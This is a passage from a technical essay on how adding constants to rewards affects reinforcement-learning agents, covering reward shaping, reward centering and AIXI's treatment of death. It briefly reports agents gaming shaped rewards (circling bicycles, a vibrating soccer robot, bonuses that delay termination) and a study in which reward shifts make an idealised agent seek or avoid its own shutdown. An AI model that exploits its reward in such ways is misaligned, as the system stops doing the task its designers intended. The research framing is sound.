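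In a framework without an empty history, a constant can still be added to the utility function. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) applies the four axioms to prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy that the agent follows forever. An interaction ends by entering an absorbing state. The paper adds three axioms. The most important is dynamic consistency: if an agent prefers one plan to another for what to do after its next action, it must still prefer that plan once it has taken the action. Together, the axioms imply that the utility of a prospect is a reward plus a discount times the expected utility of what comes next. But the utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, because nothing in the framework has to have utility 0.

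### What adding b does to the rewards

Suppose u satisfies the equation in the Markov Reward Theorem, and let u' = au + b. Then

u'(t·h) = a[r(t) + γ(t)u(h)] + b
= ar(t) + γ(t)[u'(h) − b] + b
= [ar(t) + b(1 − γ(t))] + γ(t)u'(h).

The part in square brackets on the last line is the new reward:

r'(t) = ar(t) + b(1 − γ(t)).

The empty history is now worth b instead of 0. Every history therefore includes a terminal value of b, discounted by the steps before it.

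For example, a life with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 has a return of 2.71. If a is 1 and b is 10, each reward rises by 10 × 0.1 = 1. The new rewards are worth 5.42 and the terminal value adds 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, for a total of 12.71, which is 10 more than before. A one-step life with a reward of 1 now has a reward of 2 and a terminal value of 9, so its return also rises by 10, from 1 to 11. The shorter life includes the extra 1 fewer times, but its terminal value comes sooner and is discounted less, and the two effects cancel out.

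With a fixed γ below 1, adding c to every reward therefore preserves the agent's preferences only if the terminal value changes from 0 to c/(1 − γ), which is what the agent would get by collecting c forever in the absorbing state. The exception is when every step has the same reward, as in the maze. The choice between options A and B could reverse because their terminal value stayed at 0.

If we read the discount factor γ as the probability of surviving each step, b(1 − γ) is the expected value, at each step, of receiving b on termination. With γ = 0.9 and b = 10, this is a 10% chance of receiving 10, which is worth 1.

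When γ is 1, b(1 − γ) is 0 for any b, so we can't add a nonzero constant to each step's reward and still preserve the agent's preferences. The number b appears only once, as the value of having ended. No terminal value could make up for a constant c added at each step, because the value needed, c/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The formula also covers tasks where the discount differs between steps. Suppose the last step of an episode has γ(t) = 0 and every other step has γ(t) = 1. Then adding b to every utility raises the reward for the last step by b and leaves the others unchanged. Every completed history receives b once and in full, as every outcome did in the ice cream example. If the ordinary steps have a discount of 0.9 instead, their rewards rise by 0.1b while the reward for the last step still rises by b, so it would be a mistake to add the same constant to every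 reward.

In Pitis's framework, the absorbing state's reward changes in the same way. If it was 0, it becomes b(1 − γ), and the agent receives it forever. Pitis also allows some steps to have a discount above 1, as long as the future counts for less in the long run. If a step has a discount of 1.2, adding b to every utility lowers that step's reward by 0.2b.

### Which comparisons fix the constant

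Bowling and colleagues rank policies by their first n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its n-step histories are at least as good for the agent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this rule as a semantic assumption, separate from the axioms on preferences, because it concerns what it means for a reward to express a goal.

Since the rule compares histories of the same length, adding c to every reward raises both sides by the same amount, provided γ is fixed. We therefore can't infer the constant from rankings of policies. If one policy terminates early, its history must be extended to n steps by staying in the absorbing state, and these extra steps also collect c, which didn't happen with options A and B.

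The axioms also require the agent to have preferences between histories of different lengths, such as five steps against three, or one step against none. Suppose there is no discounting and every step has a reward of either 1 or 3. The agent then always prefers an extended history to the original. If we subtract 4 from every reward, it always prefers the original. It still ranks histories of equal length as before, so the two reward functions differ only in how they rank histories of different lengths.

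The constant is fixed because completeness requires the agent to rank lives of different lengths. Temporal γ-indifference doesn't fix it by itself. When γ(t) is 1, one gamble in the axiom is an even chance of t·A or B, and the other is an even chance of t·B or A. Both have the same expected lifetime, so adding c to every reward adds the same amount to each. With discounting, their expected discounted lifetimes are equal, so the same is true.

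Including the empty history in the axiom also makes every ending worth the same, apart from the reward for the last step. Bowling and colleagues define an agent's histories as having at least one step, but their theorem and its proof use the empty history. Without it, the axiom would still determine the reward for any step that another step follows, but a history could also gain or lose an amount that depended on its last step. Dying by falling could then be worth less than dying by drowning, even if the fall and the drowning had the same reward.

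### Ranking a life against no life

Completeness requires the agent to rank every history against the empty one, but it is hard to see when an agent would face that choice. Pitis observes that an agent only chooses between futures that start from its current state, and by then it has already begun.

Pitis answers by imagining that the choice is made behind a veil of ignorance, an idea from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose without knowing what their own position will be. For an artificial agent this is only partly imaginary, since a designer decides what internal state the agent starts in. Bowling and colleagues likewise extend their theorem to preferences that belong to a designer instead of the agent. A designer can compare running a robot for an hour with leaving it switched off.

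Another answer follows from memorylessness, the assumption that the past makes no difference to preferences about the future. Under this assumption, an agent prefers one step to none at the start if and only if it would prefer one more step to stopping now. So a robot that can permanently shut itself down faces the comparison with the empty history at every moment. This answer is convincing only for agents that have some influence over when they end, because nothing other agents do depends on how they rank a life against no life.

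Some agents may be unable to compare histories of different lengths. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that completeness excludes goals based on values that can't be compared, such as happiness and justice. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. One might say the same about comparing a life with no life. An agent that can't compare histories of different lengths violates completeness, so the theorem does not give it a reward function.

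### Are the axioms demands of rationality?

An agent can violate temporal γ-indifference without being inconsistent. Suppose someone likes variety, and wants meat for dinner after fish for lunch but fish for dinner after meat for lunch. The four original axioms allow this because they allow any utilities for whole days. The fifth axiom rules this out, because under it lunch can shrink or remove the difference in utility between the two dinners but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which the only acceptable policies take different actions in two states.

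The usual reply is to include more of the past in the state. If the state at dinner time records what the person had for lunch, then meat after fish and meat after meat are different steps and can have different rewards. Pitis's general method treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent has the same preferences about what follows, but this may require infinitely many states.

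Sometimes a small addition to the state is enough to let an agent pursue goals that depend on the whole return, such as keeping it near a target. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, added the "stock", a running total of past rewards adjusted for discounting. They trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with any of several chosen scores.

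Other researchers abandon Markov rewards for such goals. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. It argues that none can both express a very wide range of goals and be optimised easily with current methods.

Dynamic consistency is more plausibly a requirement of rationality, since an agent that violates it makes plans it will later want to abandon. But a dynamically consistent agent can still care about its past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes dynamic consistency for agents whose preferences depend on a record of the past, updated at each step. For example, the lover of variety could plan at breakfast to have fish and then meat, and still want the meat at dinner.

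Rationality doesn't seem to require a fixed discount factor either. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. From the high path, jumping down to the low path as soon as possible is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. From the middle path, those two options are worth 80 and 70.

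None of these utilities looks irrational. But if γ is 0.9, the reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 for a step along the high path and 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for a step along the middle path. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −30 and staying on the middle path is worth −20, which is the wrong order. Pitis shows that the order is wrong for every fixed γ below 1. The utilities fit if the discount varies, for example with 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path. Adding b to all the utilities would then raise the reward by 0.5b for a high step and 0.125b for a middle step. Adding the same constant to every reward always changes this agent's preferences, whatever value ending has.

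The recent paper *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also relaxes the original four axioms. It drops continuity, so an agent can treat one outcome as infinitely bad. Each history then has a list of utilities instead of one. The agent compares histories by the first utility, which might represent safety, and uses the second, which might represent speed, only to break ties. The empty history still gets 0 in every position, so adding a constant to the rewards can still change behaviour, but the problem can be less serious. With a fixed discount factor, a constant added only to the rewards for speed can never make the agent choose a less safe option.

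In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) keeps independence for chance events but not for the agent's own choices, because an agent may value having options and so prefer choosing at random to having the same random outcome imposed on it. With some further axioms, the agent must choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is a positive number that measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. The value of a choice is then the average value of the chosen action plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

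This bonus can act like a constant added to every reward. If β is 1 and an agent always has three equally good actions, the bonus is log 3, or about 1.1, at every step. The agent stops receiving it when the interaction ends, so it may put off finishing a task that an agent with the same rewards and no bonus would finish at once.

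## Which changes to rewards leave the best policy alone?

Designers often want to add rewards to a task without changing which policy is best. If the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to reach it even once. Adding smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, can speed this up, but it can also easily change the best policy.

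In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist moving along a row of four places. Each move costs 1, and going on from the fourth place to the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right. The rider now gets 2 for moving right and −1 for moving left, so every round trip gains 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

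Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Rewards written by language models carry the same risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can give the agent a reason to delay termination.

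### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids these problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The reward for moving from s to s' then increases by

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

If the bicycle's four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, moving right adds 3 to the reward and moving left subtracts 3. These additions cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is still −2.

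To see why this is safe in general, add up the discounted additions along a history:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step subtracts it again. The same happens with every later state except the last, so after T steps the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent's life never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same number to the utility of every history from a given starting state, which leaves preferences unchanged under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

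The same sum can start from any later state. Under every policy, the value of each action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between these values stay the same. Klassen points out that shaping therefore preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Suppose two routes lead from state s to termination, and the discounted additions total 5 along the first and 3 along the second. If the original rewards favoured the second route by 1, the additions would make the first route better. For interactions that end, an addition that is safe in every environment must therefore have the same discounted total along every route from s to termination.

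Call that total −Φ(s). A route whose first step leads to s' has a total of F − γΦ(s'), so

F − γΦ(s') = −Φ(s),

which rearranges to the formula for potential-based shaping. Nothing is added after termination, so the potential there is 0.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this converse holds only without further assumptions about the environment or its rewards. For example, a designer who knows that every run has the same length can add a constant to every reward without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. These changes also limit what an observer can infer about rewards from behaviour.

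### The potential at termination

When an interaction ends after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish. The agent's actions can affect when and where the interaction ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with a choice between two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent's present state has a potential of 0. If γ is 0.9, shaping makes the first exit worth 900 and the second worth 100 + 9 = 109, so the agent takes the first. This happens whenever γ is above 10/99. If both exits have a potential of 0, they are worth 0 and 100 again.

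Grześ had earlier proposed a different remedy, leaving the last step's reward unshaped. This isn't enough, because the states just before the exits might have potentials of 1,000 and 10, and the agent would keep what it gained by reaching them. If the exit has a potential of 0, the last step's shaping removes this gain.

Grześ applies the rule to any state where a training run stops, even if it stops only because of a time limit. That is correct for an algorithm that treats the time limit as termination. But if the algorithm adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned after the cut-off, as Pardo and colleagues recommended, the last state should keep its potential. Shaping lowers the estimated value of that state by Φ(s_n), and the leftover term γ^n Φ(s_n) exactly offsets this reduction after discounting.

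The zero-potential rule also has a drawback. Suppose the only original reward is at the goal, and many training runs stop before reaching it. If the potential is 0 wherever a run stops, all the unsuccessful runs from the same starting state have the same return, so the returns don't show which run came closest. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) therefore deliberately breaks the rule and trains two learners at once. One learns from shaped rewards, with nonzero potentials where runs stop, and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same experience with the original rewards, and provably still converges to the best policy.

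### A constant shift with a correction at the end

Adding a constant to every reward is potential-based shaping in which every state has the same potential. If that potential is k, each step's reward changes by γk − k = −k(1 − γ). To subtract b from every reward, we set k to b/(1 − γ).

In a task that ends, the potential has to drop to 0 at termination, so the reward for the last step changes by 0 − b/(1 − γ). This gives the correction that De Asis and colleagues propose:

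- subtract b from the reward for every ordinary step;
- subtract b/(1 − γ) from the reward for the last step.

The utility axioms lead to the same correction, because the larger amount is b for the last step plus the discounted change in terminal value that those axioms require.

We can check this on options A and B. A gives a reward of 3 in one step, and B gives a reward of 1 in each of four steps. With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the last step loses 5.

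| | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3 | 3.439 | 0.439 |
| Subtract 0.5 at every step | 2.5 | 1.72 | −0.78 |
| Subtract 0.5 at ordinary steps and 5 at the last | −2 | −1.561 | 0.439 |

A ends after one step, so it is worth 3 − 5 = −2. B yields 0.5 in each of its first three steps, for a discounted total of 1.355. Its fourth step yields 1 − 5 = −4, or −2.916 after discounting, so B is worth −1.561. With the correction, both options are worth 5 less than under the original rewards, so B regains its original lead.

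Without discounting, b/(1 − γ) is infinite. De Asis and colleagues avoid this by setting the potential to b instead. The reward for an ordinary step then falls by b(1 − γ), and the reward for the last step falls by b. When γ is 1, only the last reward changes. If b is 5, for example, the undiscounted returns of A and B change from 3 and 4 to −2 and −1.

The lump sum leaves the best policy unchanged only if every policy being compared eventually ends the episode. Suppose an agent can take an exit worth 1 or stay forever with a reward of 0 per step. If we subtract 2 from the exit's reward, leaving is worth −1 and staying is still worth 0, so the agent stays. In the slides, Klassen therefore assumes for the undiscounted case that every policy reaches the absorbing state with probability 1.

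Under that assumption, the potential at termination needn't be 0. Grześ shows that without discounting it can be any number C, as long as it is the same for every ending, because C is then added exactly once to the return of every history. With discounting, C would be worth more the sooner a history ended.

### Reward centering

De Asis and colleagues wanted this correction so that they could use reward centering, which subtracts an estimated average reward, in tasks that end. Naik, Wan and colleagues had studied it in *Reward Centering* (2024) for tasks that never end.

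One of their examples has three states in a loop. One move earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value is a shared offset of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which an algorithm has to learn separately for each state. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

Naik and colleagues tested centering with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves one estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In one task, the agent decided which jobs to accept when only a few servers were free. With γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, but Q-learning with centering did not.

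They then made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. All five have the same best policy, but ordinary Q-learning learned very differently on each. Centred Q-learning performed similarly on all of them, because its estimate of the average reward quickly adjusted to include the constant.

Naik and colleagues warned against using the same method in tasks that end. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good. The correction to the last reward prevents this. With b = −1 and γ = 0.9, the earlier rewards become 0 and the last becomes −1 + 10 = 9. Discounting makes that 9 worth less the later it arrives, so finishing quickly is best again.

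De Asis and colleagues tested corrected centering in a 10×10 grid, where the agent started in one corner and the episode terminated in the opposite corner. In the version they called painful, every step had a reward of −1. In the sparse version, the agent got 1 on termination and 0 otherwise. They used Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and averaged the results over 100 runs. Centering clearly increased the rate at which the agent completed the painful grid, but made little difference in the sparse one. They had predicted this because values differ more between states in the painful grid, and they expected centering to reduce how far the estimates had to move.

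The next tests used neural networks and algorithms that learn from each step as it happens, without storing it. Each result was an average of 30 runs. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, centering improved learning in Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders and made no difference in Breakout. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, it considerably improved learning for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah and did not worsen it for Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. It also helped a simulated arm that received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached a target.

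These comparisons probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because De Asis and colleagues tried several speeds for updating b and showed the results for the best one. At a speed of 0, the method is the same as ordinary learning, so a well-tuned version should rarely do worse. They did not test centering without the correction, so the case for the correction rests on the mathematics.

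The mathematics is harder than for options A and B because the algorithm changes b as it learns, while the basic shaping theorem assumes fixed potentials. Bahrpeyma explains that potentials can change over time if each step's addition uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. But if the potentials depend on what the algorithm has learned, this result does not guarantee that the original task keeps its best policies. De Asis and colleagues dealt with this by having the algorithm learn b as a shared offset in all its value estimates. They proved that the offset and the other learned numbers converge to a unique solution when the algorithm evaluates a fixed policy using estimates that are linear in a state's features.

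### Why a harmless shift can still change learning

An agent that is still learning acts on its current estimates, and a shift in rewards changes how those estimates compare with their starting values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents with the same experiences. One receives shaped rewards, while the other receives the original rewards but starts with its estimates for each state raised by that state's potential. Wiewiora proved that both agents change their estimates by the same amounts throughout learning, and that they choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as is usual.

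In an endless task with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of 10 in every state. It therefore has the same effect on learning as starting every estimate 10 higher.

High starting estimates encourage exploration. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying 1 and the other 2. It always picks the machine with the higher estimated payment, and both estimates start at 0. If it tries the worse machine first, that machine's estimate rises above 0, and the agent never tries the other. If we subtract 3 from every payment, the machines pay −2 and −1. Whichever machine the agent tries first, that machine's estimate falls below 0, and the agent switches to the other. After some more switching, it settles on the better machine.

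Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the effect can be large in tasks where an agent has to find a goal. The time the agent needs to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low, but grows only polynomially if they start too high and the environment is deterministic.

The painful and sparse grids are another example. With γ = 0.9, the return in the painful grid is always 9 times the return in the sparse grid, minus 10, so policies rank in the same order in both. But if the estimates start at 0, each painful step makes the move just tried look worse than untried moves, so the agent tends to move to new squares. In the sparse grid, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the exit by chance. De Asis and colleagues found that both algorithms they tested did worse in the sparse grid, and suspected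 that exploration was the difficulty.

Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that subtracting a constant made agents explore more and adding one made them more conservative. Conservatism can help when an agent learns only from recorded data, because it cannot test whether an untried action is as good as it seems. The paper offers no theory of how large the constant should be.

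Other effects come from details of the software. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) added various constants to the rewards of agents trained to defend computer networks. It used PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of its value. A standard version of PPO puts a single limit on the combined size of the updates to both, so large errors in the value estimate can make the policy's updates smaller. After the researchers gave the policy and the value estimate separate neural networks and separate limits, and adjusted some other settings, the sign of the rewards was no longer the main influence on performance.

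In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared several kinds of shaping on the same tasks, also with PPO. In one task, the agent had to cross a 9×9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and touching the lava ended the run. The agent could see only part of the grid, and γ was 0.99. One potential rose as the straight-line distance to the goal fell, and another rose as the shortest safe path to the goal got shorter. Both were −1 at the start. A third group of agents got a bonus for moving closer to the goal in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away. The table gives the results for agents with a 7×7 view, averaged over 10 runs.

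| Added reward | Success rate averaged over training | Early training runs that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for moving closer | 0.00 | 7.7% |

The agents with the one-sided bonus went in loops, like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. The shortest-path potential helped the agents find the gap. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and early in training, agents trained with it died more than twice as often as agents with no shaping.

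The zero-potential rule contributed to these deaths. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava raises it to 0, which adds about 0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal adds only about 0.12. Over a whole run, the discounted additions sum to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so avoiding the lava is still the best policy. But an agent that has just begun to learn may favour the larger immediate reward.

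In a second task, with a wall in place of the lava and a 5×5 view, agents without shaping learned in all 10 runs. With the shortest-path potential, 3 of 10 runs got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. When the potential is negative, an agent that stays in place gains −Φ(s)(1 − γ) at each step, a small survival bonus. In the failed runs, staying until the time limit of 324 steps did earn a higher undiscounted total (2.51 to 2.77) than reaching the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

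One test of this explanation was to raise the potential of every non-terminal state by 1. This is a constant shift with the correction at the end, because it subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each ordinary step and 1 from the reward for the last. Staying in place now brought a small penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned. So the bonus for staying in place can't be the whole explanation, and the cause of the loops is still unknown.

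## What is the end of a life worth to an idealised agent?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a theory of ideal reinforcement learning. Its definition does not explicitly assign a value to the end of the agent's life, but it implies a value of 0. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore make such an agent seek its own end instead of avoiding it.

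At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers all the computable ones and gives each a starting probability. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, simpler environments get exponentially higher probabilities. In the usual version, an environment's starting probability halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another starts out 1/1024 as probable. AIXI updates these probabilities as percepts arrive and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted return.

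No computer can run AIXI exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by supposing that some program computes AIXI's actions. An environment could then run the same program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what the program computed, and give a reward of 1 at every step once the agent deviated. AIXI would learn that its usual behaviour brought no reward and would deviate, so the program would not have computed its actions.

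### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

The probabilities of everything that could happen next normally sum to 1, but AIXI's can sum to less. A function that assigns probabilities in this way is a semimeasure. *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (Campbell, 2013) gives an example with strings of 0s and 1s. The string 010 has a probability of 0.6, while 0100 has 0.3 and 0101 has 0.1. These are the only two ways 010 can continue, but their probabilities add up to 0.4 rather than 0.6. Once 010 has appeared, the chance of a 0 next is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2, the chance of a 1 is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, and the remaining 1/3 is assigned to neither.

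The shortfall comes from programs that stop producing output. A program may print 010 and then halt or loop forever without printing anything more. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so we can't exclude them all.

A more general obstacle is that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next symbol, we can build a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. It follows that no computable set of ordinary probabilities can cover all the others. Semimeasures get around part of the problem. Among those that a program can approximate from below, there is a universal one,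 which gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as primarily a "formal necessity" for obtaining this universal semimeasure.

The shortfall never quite disappears because, as Campbell points out, for any string there is a program that prints it and then stops, and this program always has some weight.

### Missing probability as death

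When an agent's probabilities for the possible next percepts sum to less than 1, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In this framework, an agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. So if the probabilities sum to 0.9, the agent estimates a 10% chance of dying at that step.

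They compare this with the more familiar device of an absorbing state. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment as follows:

- every ordinary percept keeps its probability;
- a new "death percept" gets the missing probability;
- once the death percept has appeared, it repeats forever;
- its reward is 0.

The second environment's probabilities sum to 1. Martin and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that every policy has the same value in both environments. After death, the agent gets no rewards in the first environment and only rewards of 0 in the second, so its return is the same. An agent with missing probability therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 at every later step, even though its definition doesn't specify that reward.

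Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that knows its environment and can take an action that causes certain, immediate death. This action is worth exactly 0. They assume that at least one other action is worth something other than 0, since otherwise every action would be worth the same and the choice would not matter.

If no reward is negative, that other action must be worth more than 0, so the agent will not take the fatal one (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that leaves some chance of survival is worth less than 0, so the agent will take the fatal one (Theorem 8).

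Rewards for AIXI conventionally range from 0 to 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and death becomes the best possible outcome. For example, an agent that could earn 0.9 at every step forever would rather live, but after the subtraction it would earn −0.1 at every step and rather die. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this to make a dangerous agent shut itself down, though they warn that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

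They find it surprising that a shift can do this, because agents that use ordinary probabilities usually keep the same preferences when their rewards are shifted. Leike and Hutter similarly write that rescaling rewards leaves the best policies unchanged "if the environment ν is a measure", meaning that its probabilities sum to 1. In this framework, such an environment never stops producing percepts, so every policy has the same discounted lifetime and the constant makes no difference.

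The environment with the death percept is also a measure, but adding c to its other rewards is guaranteed to preserve the agent's preferences only if we also add c to the death percept's reward, as with any other absorbing state. Without a death percept, there is no reward after death to adjust, so this correction requires adding a death percept first.

An agent that has to learn about its environment also becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to a safe environment and an otherwise identical one with a 50% chance of death at every step. After surviving 10 steps, it considers the safe one 1,024 times as likely, because only its own death could have been evidence for the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it takes falls towards 0 even when the true chance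 does not. AIXI may still believe, however, that actions it has never tried would kill it.

### A perilous environment

Theorems 7 and 8 cover only certain death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which death is a matter of chance. At each step of their "perilous" environment, the agent can take action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which has a 50% chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is a discount factor of 1/2 scaled so that the weights sum to 1.

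A policy of always taking action 1 is worth 1. With a policy of always taking action 2, the agent has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on, so its value is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The safe policy is therefore better. Wyeth and Hutter do not consider adding a constant c to the rewards, but the effect follows from their definitions. The safe policy's value becomes 1 + c. The risky policy's value becomes 2/3 + c/3, because its expected discounted lifetime is a third as long. The two values are equal when c is −1/2, and the risky policy is better for any c below that.

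If c is −0.6, for instance, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the policies are worth 0.4 and about 0.47. Both rewards are still positive, so by Theorem 7 this agent would never choose certain death, but it accepts a 50% chance of death at every step. A third action that led to certain death would be worth 0, and the agent would prefer it only if c were below −2, where both of the other rewards are negative.

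If the agent also receives c at every step after its death, the risky policy gains another 2c/3, because on average two thirds of the total discount weight falls after death under that policy. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 + c, which is 1/3 less than the safe policy whatever c is.

These calculations count every reward the agent receives before it dies. The original definition of AIXI's value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts only histories that go on forever. In their example of how this can go wrong, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under the iterative definition the first action is worth nothing, so the agent takes the second.

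In the perilous environment, the chance of surviving n risky steps is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The iterative definition therefore gives the risky policy a value of 0 for every c. The safe policy is still worth 1 + c, so the preference reverses at c = −1 instead of c = −1/2. Leike and Hutter favour the newer definition, partly because a program can approximate the resulting agent more easily. They take no position on whether it is reasonable to assume that an environment might end.

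### Utilities for histories that stop

When an agent's goal is to collect rewards, the obvious value of a history that stops after five steps is the discounted sum of its five rewards. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to agents with other goals, such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, whose goal is to make surprising observations. A utility function defined only on endless histories doesn't determine the value of a history that stops. If we interpret the shortfall in probability as a chance of death, we must also assign a utility to every finite history.

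Once they have done so, the agent can maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure of the kind they consider corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over both finite and infinite histories. The probability that a history stops at a given point is the probability missing there. In Campbell's example, the probability that the sequence stops after 010 is 0.2.

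Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore applies again, as long as we add the same constant to the utilities of all histories, finite and infinite.

If the utilities of finite histories are chosen freely, the agent may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an undiscounted agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It always does better by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever. They therefore require the utility function to be continuous, which means that as a history gets longer, later events must make less and less difference to its utility.

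A fixed bonus for ending can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, with the same weights as before, and can end its life whenever it likes. If ending adds 1 to its utility no matter when it happens, a life of n steps is worth (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 1 = 2 − 1/2ⁿ. This grows with each further step, but a life that never ends is worth only 1, so there is no best time to stop. If we discount the bonus to 1/2ⁿ, a life of any length is worth exactly 1, so no stopping time is better than another.

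### Is the shortfall really a chance of death?

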